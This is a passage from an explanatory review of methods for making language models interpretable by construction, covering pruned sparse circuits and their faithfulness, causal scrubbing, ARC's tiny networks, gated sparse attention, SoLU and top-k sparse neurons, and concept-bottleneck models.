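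Some circuits left out steps that the full model performs. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the person's name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence still picked up the name.

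Other nodes had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another seemed to detect questions in the pruned circuit, but its activity in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have described something the full model does not contain.

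The two-name task shows how this can lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. During pruning, the two people in each sentence always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 runs produced circuits that used only the wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Someone relying on one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the full model fails on such prompts.

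### How normalisation hides missing parts

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, a step that divides the numbers in the residual stream by their typical size. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the evidence for the right answer, for a total of 5, and the typical size of the stream is 10. After normalisation, the evidence is 0.5. If pruning keeps only 5 of those nodes and removes most of the other activity, the total falls to 0.5, but the typical size might fall to 1. The normalised evidence is then still 0.5, so 5 nodes appear to have the same effect as 50.

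To prevent this, the researcher ran the full model first, recorded the number by which each normalisation step divided, and forced the pruned model to use the same numbers. The circuits became much larger at any given loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts for the larger of two models, but worse for the smaller one. The researcher found the smaller model's result surprising and thought the pruning settings might explain it. OpenAI's models have a similar normalisation step. OpenAI's procedure also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores after pruning, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled.

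OpenAI's method freezes removed nodes at their average values, whereas the replication set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The researcher later thought that those larger circuits might have been more faithful, so the replication's failures may overstate the problem with OpenAI's own circuits. They are also weak evidence about sparse training. The researcher concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that a method which rewards only small size and low loss will tend to produce appealing but misleading explanations. It is still unknown whether sparse models have smaller *faithful* circuits than dense ones.

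### How much OpenAI's own checks rule out

Gao and colleagues rely mainly on the necessity test, in which the damage was severe and grew slightly with circuit size. This is good evidence that the nodes matter to the full model. It does not show that the explanation of what they do is correct, because a node can be essential for a reason other than the one given in its label.

They also defend freezing removed nodes at their average values. This can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, but they argue that such states should hurt performance much more often than help it. That argument is less reassuring for a pruned circuit than for one picked at random, because pruning searches for the unusual cases in which removing nodes does no harm. The nonsense circuit shows that such cases exist, at least when removed nodes are set to zero.

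Their better argument concerns *activation patching*, a common alternative that replaces a node's value with its value on a paired prompt. In the task where a variable is either a set or a string, both prompts use the same variable name. Patching therefore doesn't change the values of the nodes that copy the name, and would leave them out of the circuit. Freezing those nodes at their averages erases the name, so the circuit has to include them to work.

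The evidence is also better for some circuits than for others. The researchers checked their accounts of the bracket-counting and string-closing circuits in the full model, with nothing removed, so those results don't depend on whether pruning is a fair test. For most of the 20 tasks, they measured only the circuit's size, and the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models is based on the average of those sizes.

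### Tests that are harder to pass

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a stricter method. Causal scrubbing treats an explanation as a list of changes that should make no difference, and then makes them. For the string-closing circuit, it would involve two kinds of change:

- If a neuron records only whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark, its value on one double-quoted string should work equally well on any other. The test swaps such values between texts.
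- If a node is irrelevant, any value it takes on ordinary text should do. The test replaces its value with one from a randomly chosen text, where OpenAI's test always uses the average.

If performance drops, the explanation has missed something. Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Only some of their tasks allow swaps of the first kind, and in early experiments even the second kind alone was much harder to pass than freezing nodes at their averages. They think full confidence requires some version of causal scrubbing.

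The choice of replacement values can affect conclusions about sparsity, not just the score of a single circuit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared a dense vision transformer with versions that had 70% or 90% of their weights pruned. With nodes frozen at their averages, circuits in the 90% version took up 1.46 percentage points more of the nodes than circuits in the dense model. With values from other images, the difference fell to 0.18 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 70% version, the same change raised the difference from 0.70 to 1.09 points. Removing weights did not make the circuits smaller in either version, but this model was pruned after training, whereas OpenAI's models were sparse for much of theirs.

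Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between explanations that allow exactly the same swaps. For example, the explanation that a neuron detects even numbers and the explanation that it detects numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 will pass or fail together. An explanation can also fail a strict version of the test because it omits unimportant noise.

Another approach tests for cancellation by removing different combinations of nodes instead of always removing everything outside the circuit. In the example with P and Q, freezing both changes nothing, but a random choice will freeze exactly one of them half the time, which exposes the error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this idea in a method for splitting a trained model's weights into components. For each input, the method gives each component an importance between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 has to stay fully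 on, while one with importance 0 can be set to any strength from fully off to fully on, and the model's output should stay about the same.

Researchers working on such methods first used random strengths and later let an adversary search for the most damaging ones. An adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by combining many small pieces of noise on a particular input, so the researchers make it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. A natural next step, suggested in the replication, is to build a good test of faithfulness into the pruning method and see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

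The replication included one rough attempt at such a test. It ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep the network's activity in its normal range.

### When two models seem to share a circuit

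Even a repeatable extraction method can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Sheng and Fu tested this with their models of logical proofs. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and each problem gives some known facts and a goal. Four of the nine tasks need one rule, such as combining a proof of *p* and a proof of *q* into a proof of "*p* and *q*", and the other five need several. For example, to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" without a proof of *r*, the model has to choose the left side and then combine the proofs of *p* and *q*. The names and irrelevant facts change between examples but the rules stay fixed, so a difference between two circuits cannot come from a change in the task.

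They extracted three kinds of circuit from a dense model and from four sparse ones with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of their weights at zero. The first kind is a core of neurons and attention outputs, the second is a wider graph that adds the parts that read, write and route information, and the third is a pruned graph similar to OpenAI's. To compare two models, they took the ten highest-scoring items from each and divided the number of items in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of ten share eight items, the overlap is 8 divided by 12, or about 0.67.

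The attention heads of the dense and 75%-sparse models had an overlap of 0.666, but most of this came from how the program broke ties, so it is weak evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Each head's score was the number of selected connections passing through it, and many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores. The program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

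They also compared connections grouped by layer and by the types of parts they join. The overlap was 0.163, while random choices weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. At the other three sparsity levels, the overlap was somewhat above chance, for instance 0.326 against 0.186 at 50%. Two extractions from the same 75%-sparse model overlapped by about 0.80, but this is weak evidence of agreement because there were so few candidates that random choices gave 0.77. The full rankings agreed much better than chance, so the extraction was more repeatable than the top-ten lists suggest.

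A circuit can do well on a test of sufficiency partly because it contains components that every task in the family needs, such as those that read the format of the problem. For each task that needs several rules, Sheng and Fu kept only the core circuits for its component rules, which preserved 92% of the correct predictions in the 75%-sparse model. As a control, they kept circuits for the wrong rules instead, and this still preserved 72%. Keeping the same number of random nodes preserved 33%.

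In a necessity test on the same sparse model, the researchers removed the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. These nodes therefore do something specific to combining rules, but each task has from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 of them, far too many to read. In related experiments, the core circuits kept between 51% and 78% of all eligible nodes on average. These results provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's 12-node circuit is faithful, but they suggest that moderate sparsity is not enough to produce small circuits.

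### Networks of a few hundred weights

People might not understand a circuit even if it is both small and faithful. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Each network is small enough to print on a page, so there is no need to extract a circuit from it. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

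Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also counts, in bits, the surprising facts that must be checked in the explanation, and requires that the total not exceed the number of bits needed to select the network in training.

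The simplest case it describes is a network with 10 weights that reads two numbers and reports which is smaller. ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights and a few relations between them, which used about 40 bits. From these it derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. The explanation goes through the possible cases one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth, so the approach fails on larger networks.

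ARC has so far been unable to fully explain a network with 432 weights. The network reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could explain some of its 16 neurons. One holds the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. After 3, 1 and 7, the first neuron holds 3 and the second holds 4. If the next number is 5, they hold 7 and 0. Other neurons use these two to compute the largest number with one position left out. This helps because the largest number that remains after leaving out the overall largest is the second largest.

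ARC used this idea to design a 99% accurate network by hand, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no counterpart in it. The five trained neurons that ARC could describe have only a few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are more densely connected. This fits the case for sparse training, but it also shows that a network with few weights can still be hard to read if they are densely arranged.

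People who took up ARC's challenge have since worked out roles for more of the neurons, mostly by watching their activity. ARC's standard, however, requires deriving such facts from the weights. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called these networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching the accuracy of random testing as a practical intermediate target.

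## Can attention be made sparse without losing capability?

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and make the attention between tokens sparse. In each head of an ordinary transformer, every token attends at least slightly to every token before it. Each of these links is called an *attention edge*. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so it has about 300,000 edges on a 64-token text. Most are weak, but together they can carry a lot of information.

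*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with small transformers that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model and one trained with a penalty on attention edges both get the sums right. The ordinary model spreads information about each digit over all the positions in the text, while the penalised model's attention resembles the method children learn at school. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits above it in the sum. In the second layer, it attends to the carry, but only when there is one. The researchers wanted to know whether the same penalty could reorganise a language model that had already been trained.

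### A gate on every edge

A penalty on the attention strengths would make many of them small but never exactly zero, so information would still get through. Draye and colleagues therefore give every edge a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0):

A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j))

Here q_i is the query of the token that reads, k_j is the key of the token it reads from, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The better the query matches the key, the more likely the gate is to open. The head then multiplies each attention strength by its gate:

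output_i = Σ_j A_ij · softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

In this formula, v_j is the value of token j and d is the number of channels in each key. The gate uses the model's existing queries and keys, so it adds no weights, and one can load a trained model into the new design unchanged.

Suppose a head has 64 channels and a token's query matches the keys of three tokens with scores of 4, −2 and −6. The ordinary attention strengths are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, so the head reads substantially from all three. The gates open with probabilities of about 0.98, 0.12 and 0.002. If only the first gate opens, the head reads only 0.57 times the first token's value. The expected number of open edges is the sum of the three probabilities, about 1.1. Gradient descent can reduce this sum because it changes smoothly with the weights, which a plain count of edges does not.

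All of a token's gates can also close at once. In an ordinary head, the attention strengths must add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is useful, often the token that marks the start of the text. In the original GPT-2, attention to that token stayed high through the later layers, while in the gated version it was close to zero from the sixth layer on.

### Pressure that adjusts itself

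With an ordinary penalty, someone has to choose how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Draye and colleagues instead choose the highest loss they will accept, τ, and look for the fewest edges that achieve it:

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

E|A_l| is the expected number of open edges in layer l, and CE is the usual prediction loss. To solve this by gradient descent, they combine the two parts with a multiplier λ:

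max over λ > 0, min over θ of [ Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ) ]

Here λ multiplies the prediction error, so a high λ means a *weak* pressure towards simplicity. Training alternates between adjusting the weights θ to lower the expression in brackets and adjusting λ to raise it. If the target loss is 2.29 and the actual loss is 2.27, λ falls, and closing gates matters more. If the loss is 2.35, λ rises until the predictions improve. About a quarter of the way through training the larger of the two main models, the loss suddenly jumped, and the pressure towards simplicity eased until the model recovered. The researchers also rewarded the sparse model for matching the original model's output probabilities, which made training more stable.

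### Checking the edges against a known answer

Nobody knows which tokens a language model ought to read, so it is hard to tell whether the surviving edges are the right ones. The method's predecessor, *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), avoided this problem. It used the same gates and a similar constraint in a model that predicts how objects move, with one token for each object. In a simulation, researchers know which objects affect each other at any moment. For example, two billiard balls affect each other only when they collide.

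In a version of the game Pong, the sparse model's edges differed from the true ones by 1.51 on average, compared with 6.37 for an ordinary transformer. In a simulation with ladders, cannons and balls, the figures were 1.17 and 6.29. The researchers counted an attention link in the ordinary transformer as an edge if it was stronger than a threshold, and they chose the threshold most favorable to that model. The sparse model also predicted slightly better in both simulations.

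Sparse attention affected the model's predictions as well as its readability. When Lei and colleagues took recordings of real traffic and removed vehicles that people had judged irrelevant, the ordinary transformer's prediction error changed by about 33%, and the sparse model's by less than 22%. The sparse model had apparently learned to rely less on those vehicles. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) has since used the SPARTAN design to learn which parameters of a physical system influence which of its parts.

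Information can travel between two tokens through a third, so SPARTAN multiplies the gate matrices of all its layers to count the *paths* between tokens, and penalises those. The version for language models, by Draye and colleagues, counts the edges in each layer separately. Attention can therefore look sparse in every layer while information still spreads widely. For example, if every token reads from two others in each layer, three layers can bring it information from as many as 26 others.

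### The cost in capability

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

| Model | Loss before | Target | Loss after | Edges still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

For GPT-2, this leaves about 5 of the 2,080 possible edges per head in a text of 64 tokens, so in most heads most tokens attend to nothing. OLMo-7B keeps a little over one edge per token in each head. Both models become slightly worse at predicting the next token. The rise in loss corresponds to an increase in perplexity, the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between, of about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo-7B. On a range of benchmarks, the sparse OLMo-7B scored close to the original.

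Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on a single H100 chip. That is modest compared with training sparse weights, which increases the compute needed a hundredfold or more. The sparse models are no faster to run, however, because the program has to compare every query with every key to determine which gates are closed. The researchers' implementation is slightly slower than the standard one.

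The researchers trained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens and OLMo-7B on sequences of 512, and edges might be easier to discard when there is little text to search. To check this, they also trained dense and sparse versions of LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with a window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges. It found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%. The researchers call these results preliminary. Both tests require the model to find one item in a long text, which may need far fewer edges than combining many items.

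### Are the circuits smaller?

To find circuits, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts. In the first prompt of one pair, some demonstrations lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", so the next number should be above 63. The second prompt gave the starting year as 1301. The researchers patched one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked heads they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to preserve 90% of that preference. They did the same for individual edges.

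On a simple copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. In those 9 heads, each token mostly read from one token a fixed distance back, which is a well-known way for transformers to copy a repeated sequence. The sparse models also needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges on the other tasks, which were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year, and filling in the name of an argument in a function's documentation.

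The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in edges. The sparse models have over 200 times fewer open edges in total, so their circuits were almost certain to have fewer edges too. Training did not directly penalise the number of heads, but the reduction in heads is small at the lower end of the range. The ranking also tests each component alone, so it can miss heads that substitute for one another. For each model, the researchers reported whichever way of freezing components gave the smaller circuits. Ranking the components across many prompts instead of one gave similar results, but this method relies on the same kind of patching, and the general doubts about whether extracted circuits are faithful still apply.

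A model can also have smaller circuits without being sparser overall. *Self-Ablating Transformers* limited how many neurons and attention units could be active at once in small models trained on children's stories. The models' circuits became more localised, but the models as a whole became less sparse.

Every task in the OLMo-7B and GPT-2 experiments has a short answer that depends on a few words in the prompt. Draye and colleagues did not study deception, refusal of harmful requests or any other behaviour that matters for safety, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

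### From where to what

A list of heads shows where information moves but not what the information is. Draye and colleagues connected the two using *attribution graphs*, which trace how concepts inside a model influence each other and its answer. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate GPT-2's MLP blocks with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph links features that influence one another.

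If two linked features belong to different tokens, the influence has to pass through attention. In a dense model, dozens of heads may each carry part of it. The researchers measured each head's share by blocking the routes through that head and calculating how much the total influence changed. Across ten graphs, 90% of a link's strength passed through 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original, and through 16.1 times fewer pairs of queries and keys. Closed gates contribute nothing, so the program could skip them, and the time to analyse a graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

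Given the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the model should answer "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from features on the word "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last token. Features for size and opposition shape the key they attend to, and features for text inside quotation marks shape the query. The researchers conclude that the heads' values then turn "large" into "small".

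Closing gates does little to explain that last step, which is the one a reader would most like to understand. The MLP blocks are still dense, and the graph describes them only through the transcoder's imitation. For this prompt, the imitation scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means that no influence passed through the part it fails to capture. Even after pruning, the graph had 82 features for one short sentence. The researchers did not repeat the analysis on OLMo-7B because training a transcoder for it would have cost too much.

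Saying that a head reads "large" can mislead, because by the later layers that position also holds information from other words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between input words and the internal representations at the same positions in three text classification tasks, with or without sparse attention. The features in an attribution graph help because they describe what a position contains, not just which word was there.

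A more direct approach is to make the values themselves readable. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, leaves the attention pattern dense but restricts each channel of a head's value to between 0 and 1, so that the channel can act as a detector for some property of the token. Added training pressures favour channels that respond rarely and decisively. In models with 125 million weights, 44–62% of the channels became selective detectors, while language-model quality stayed about the same. Some channels still respond to several unrelated things, and Oskin trained each design only once.

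The sparse GPT-2 is also a poor guide to how the original works. The two models shared about 40–50% of their most important heads but only 5–10% of their edges, compared with 2–5% of edges when heads were matched at random. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted training to find simpler mechanisms, not preserve the old ones. Anyone who wants those simpler mechanisms would therefore have to use the sparse model. This is more realistic for sparse attention than for sparse weights, because the model with sparse attention is nearly as capable as the one it replaces.

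### Sparse attention built for speed

Some large models already use sparse attention, though they use it to save computation on long texts. Comparing every token with every earlier one takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds a small component called a lightning indexer, which scores the earlier tokens for each new one. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but this takes much less computation than full attention would.

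DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the model's existing attention, summed over all heads, and then trained the whole model with the limit in place on another 944 billion tokens. It found no substantial loss of performance on short or long texts in its tests. This is good evidence that a large, capable model can do without most of its edges on long texts, but it is not evidence that the model became easier to read.

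DeepSeek's limit of 2,048 tokens is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text, but this figure isn't directly comparable to those for the gated models, because all of DeepSeek's heads share the same selection and each can spread its attention over all 2,048 tokens. The limit removes nothing from shorter texts, so every head would be fully dense on texts as short as those used to train the sparse GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. Draye and colleagues argue that a fixed limit suits interpretation badly because the right number of tokens varies between heads and contexts. With gates, one head can attend to a single token while another attends to fifty or none.

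Newer attention designs built for speed make the links between tokens harder to read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges groups of tokens into single entries before selecting among them, so a selected entry no longer identifies one token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer form of this compressed attention in 38 of its 40 layers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reduces delays in DeepSeek's earlier method, which the GLM-5 models also use, by letting a layer use a selection made for a previous layer. That selection shows even less about which tokens matter for the layer using it. A survey of attention designs, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), describes using interpretability to guide efficiency as "almost entirely unexplored".

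## Do sparse activations give readable neurons, or does the complexity move elsewhere?

Sparse attention leaves the MLP blocks dense, and people can read those blocks only if they can tell what each neuron responds to. Activation sparsity is the most direct attempt to make this possible. If only a few neurons can be active on any input, the network has less room for superposition, so each neuron should respond to one thing. This seems to work for the neurons people look at. It is harder to show that the whole model has become simpler, because the same information may have moved to a part that nobody checks.

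### Making neurons compete

An early attempt came from Anthropic, shortly before its work on toy models of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks with a new one, SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all neuron values in a layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that sum to 1, and the largest values get most of the total. The function then multiplies each neuron's value by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

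SoLU favours concepts stored in a single neuron over concepts spread across several. Suppose a layer of four neurons can store a concept as either (4, 0, 0, 0) or (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU shrinks the first only slightly, to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

To test whether the neurons had become readable, some of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with between 1 and 40 layers, SoLU raised the proportion of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the proportion rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers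 don't know why, but the neurons of large models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise.

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU. The models then performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. But the researchers came to suspect that the extra step worked partly by allowing superposition to return.

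### How small activations got through

Layer normalisation removes differences in overall size, which is also why it made some pruned circuits look stronger than they were. Here it turns both (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). So if SoLU shrinks a pattern because it is spread over many neurons, the layer normalisation that follows can restore it to full strength.

The algebra shows how much of SoLU's effect this undoes. Softmax divides every neuron's exponential by the same total, and layer normalisation cancels any factor that all the neurons share. Therefore:

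LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division that makes the neurons compete changes the numbers researchers inspect, but not what the rest of the network receives. The exponential still exaggerates large values, so some pressure towards dedicated neurons remains.

One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large.

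Elhage and colleagues suggest that their models had two tiers of concepts. Concepts in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Those in the second tier are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier concept is active. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could easily miss the second tier and believe they understood the whole layer. The researchers still thought SoLU was worthwhile because it let them interpret many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress.

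The researchers who developed SoLU have since become more pessimistic about their measure of readability, which covers only strong activations. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to have readable strong activations. Some of the improvement in readability may have come from the extra normalisation rather than SoLU, since a 16-layer model with only that normalisation scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

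### Eight neurons at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) replaced this soft competition with a hard limit. Each MLP layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a later step has no suppressed values to restore. The layer's output is the sum of eight fixed vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

The main model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each and was trained on short children's stories. A neuron that never reaches the top eight is useless, so every 1,000 steps the training program resets neurons that rarely activate.

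To score a neuron's readability, a language model processes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Ten of them do, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the average score for 100 neurons from each model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
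|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making a dense model wider helps a little, but limiting the number of active neurons helps much more. This is better evidence than the SoLU experiment because a description has to distinguish new passages that activate the neuron from those that don't. However, the test samples active passages in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations still count for little.

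The researchers also published examples of weaker activations for 20 neurons. Some fit the neurons' descriptions well. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to phrases such as "learned a hard lesson" responds weakly to "learned that". Others fit less well. One neuron is most active on the punctuation just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its peak strength it also responds to the word "it" where no surprise follows. Removing the suppressed values therefore does not guarantee that a neuron's weak activations mean the same thing as its strong ones.

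The model also has small circuits. For 15 of 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a set of at most 50 neurons that preserved 95% of the probability of the model's answer, and the median size was 12 neurons. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat", and switching them off cut its probability to a fifth. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits had to work on every example of a task. Some are also incomplete. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" at the end of a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but removing them left 90% of the probability, so other neurons can evidently do the same job.

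### Paying for sparsity with width

The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. To measure this tradeoff, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active at once. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layer 2.3 times wider brings the loss back down, since 8^0.4 is about 2.3.

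The researchers see this as a promising route to larger readable models. But the factor of 2.3 applies to making a sparse model sparser, while replacing a dense model took a factor of eight. Extra width also stops helping if the new neurons go unused. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons almost never activated, compared with 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same limit of eight.

Understanding the whole model therefore takes more reading. The sparse model's neurons are each easier to describe, but it has about 41,000 MLP neurons, compared with about 5,000 in the dense model of equal loss. Much of the information now lies in which neurons are active, since there are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192.

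The researchers also did the reverse, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which it did fairly accurately. The typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns involving the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Many readable neurons or fewer unreadable ones can therefore do roughly the same computation. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, and here the concepts came from training on real sentences, not from the experimenters.

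How far this extends to capable models is unknown. This model's neurons respond to grammar, the states of characters and the conventions of children's stories. The researchers say a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. The sparsity limit applies only to the MLP layers, and the attention heads are as hard to read as in any other model.

### Mixtures of experts

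Very wide layers take a lot of computation if the program has to calculate every neuron's value before it can find the top eight. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this by using a small component called a *router* to choose which few blocks, or experts, process each token. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of models built to be interpretable, count this as a form of transparency because the route through the model is explicit. But a route shows only which experts handled a token, and an expert can be as hard to interpret as any dense layer. Korznikov and colleagues note that the units in ordinary mixtures of experts remain polysemantic.

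Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a mixture of experts to be readable. They note that a mixture of experts is equivalent to a single very wide MLP layer with most of its neurons switched off. They made the neurons within each expert sparse as well, and changed the router so that it tends to select the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. In tests on chess and ordinary text, the model performed about as well as dense models and predicted text better than GPT-2. Its neurons also scored higher for interpretability than the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break down the activity of a finished model. This suggests that, at the scale of GPT-2, a model can be made wide enough for readable neurons without too much computation. The design ensures that few neurons are active, but researchers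 still have to test whether each one has a single meaning.

### A model with 33,732 named concepts

With all these methods, people have to work out what each neuron means after training. To build a *concept bottleneck*, developers instead start by choosing concepts that people understand, then train the model to make its predictions through them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model of this kind from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion weights and is the largest such language model its developers know of.

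1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with topics, purposes and styles. The researchers grouped the tags and added some further categories, which gave a list of 33,732 concepts.
2. A second model used this list to label the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens in all.
3. The researchers inserted a module between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores possible output tokens. For each token, it splits the transformer's final vector, h, into three parts:

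h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 more concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

The scoring step is linear, so the score of each possible output is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from a concept for football, 1 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Deleting the football concept from the sum would lower the word's score from 4.5 to 1.5. Most methods for explaining a finished model can only estimate such effects.

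### What an exact explanation guarantees

The three parts add up to h exactly because the residual is defined as h − k − u, and they would do so even if the concept vectors were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model relied mostly on the residual, the split could be exact and still explain almost nothing. They therefore add a training penalty for whatever the named concepts leave out and the unnamed ones fail to account for, and they randomly drop parts of the residual during training so that the model relies on it less.

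The concept module's reported share of the model's scores is 87.6%, or 89.3% after training to follow instructions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could put into words. It also ignores whether each contribution raises or lowers the score. If the named concepts add 10 points, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the module's share is 19 of 20 points, or 95%. But the final score is 2, and half of that comes from the residual.

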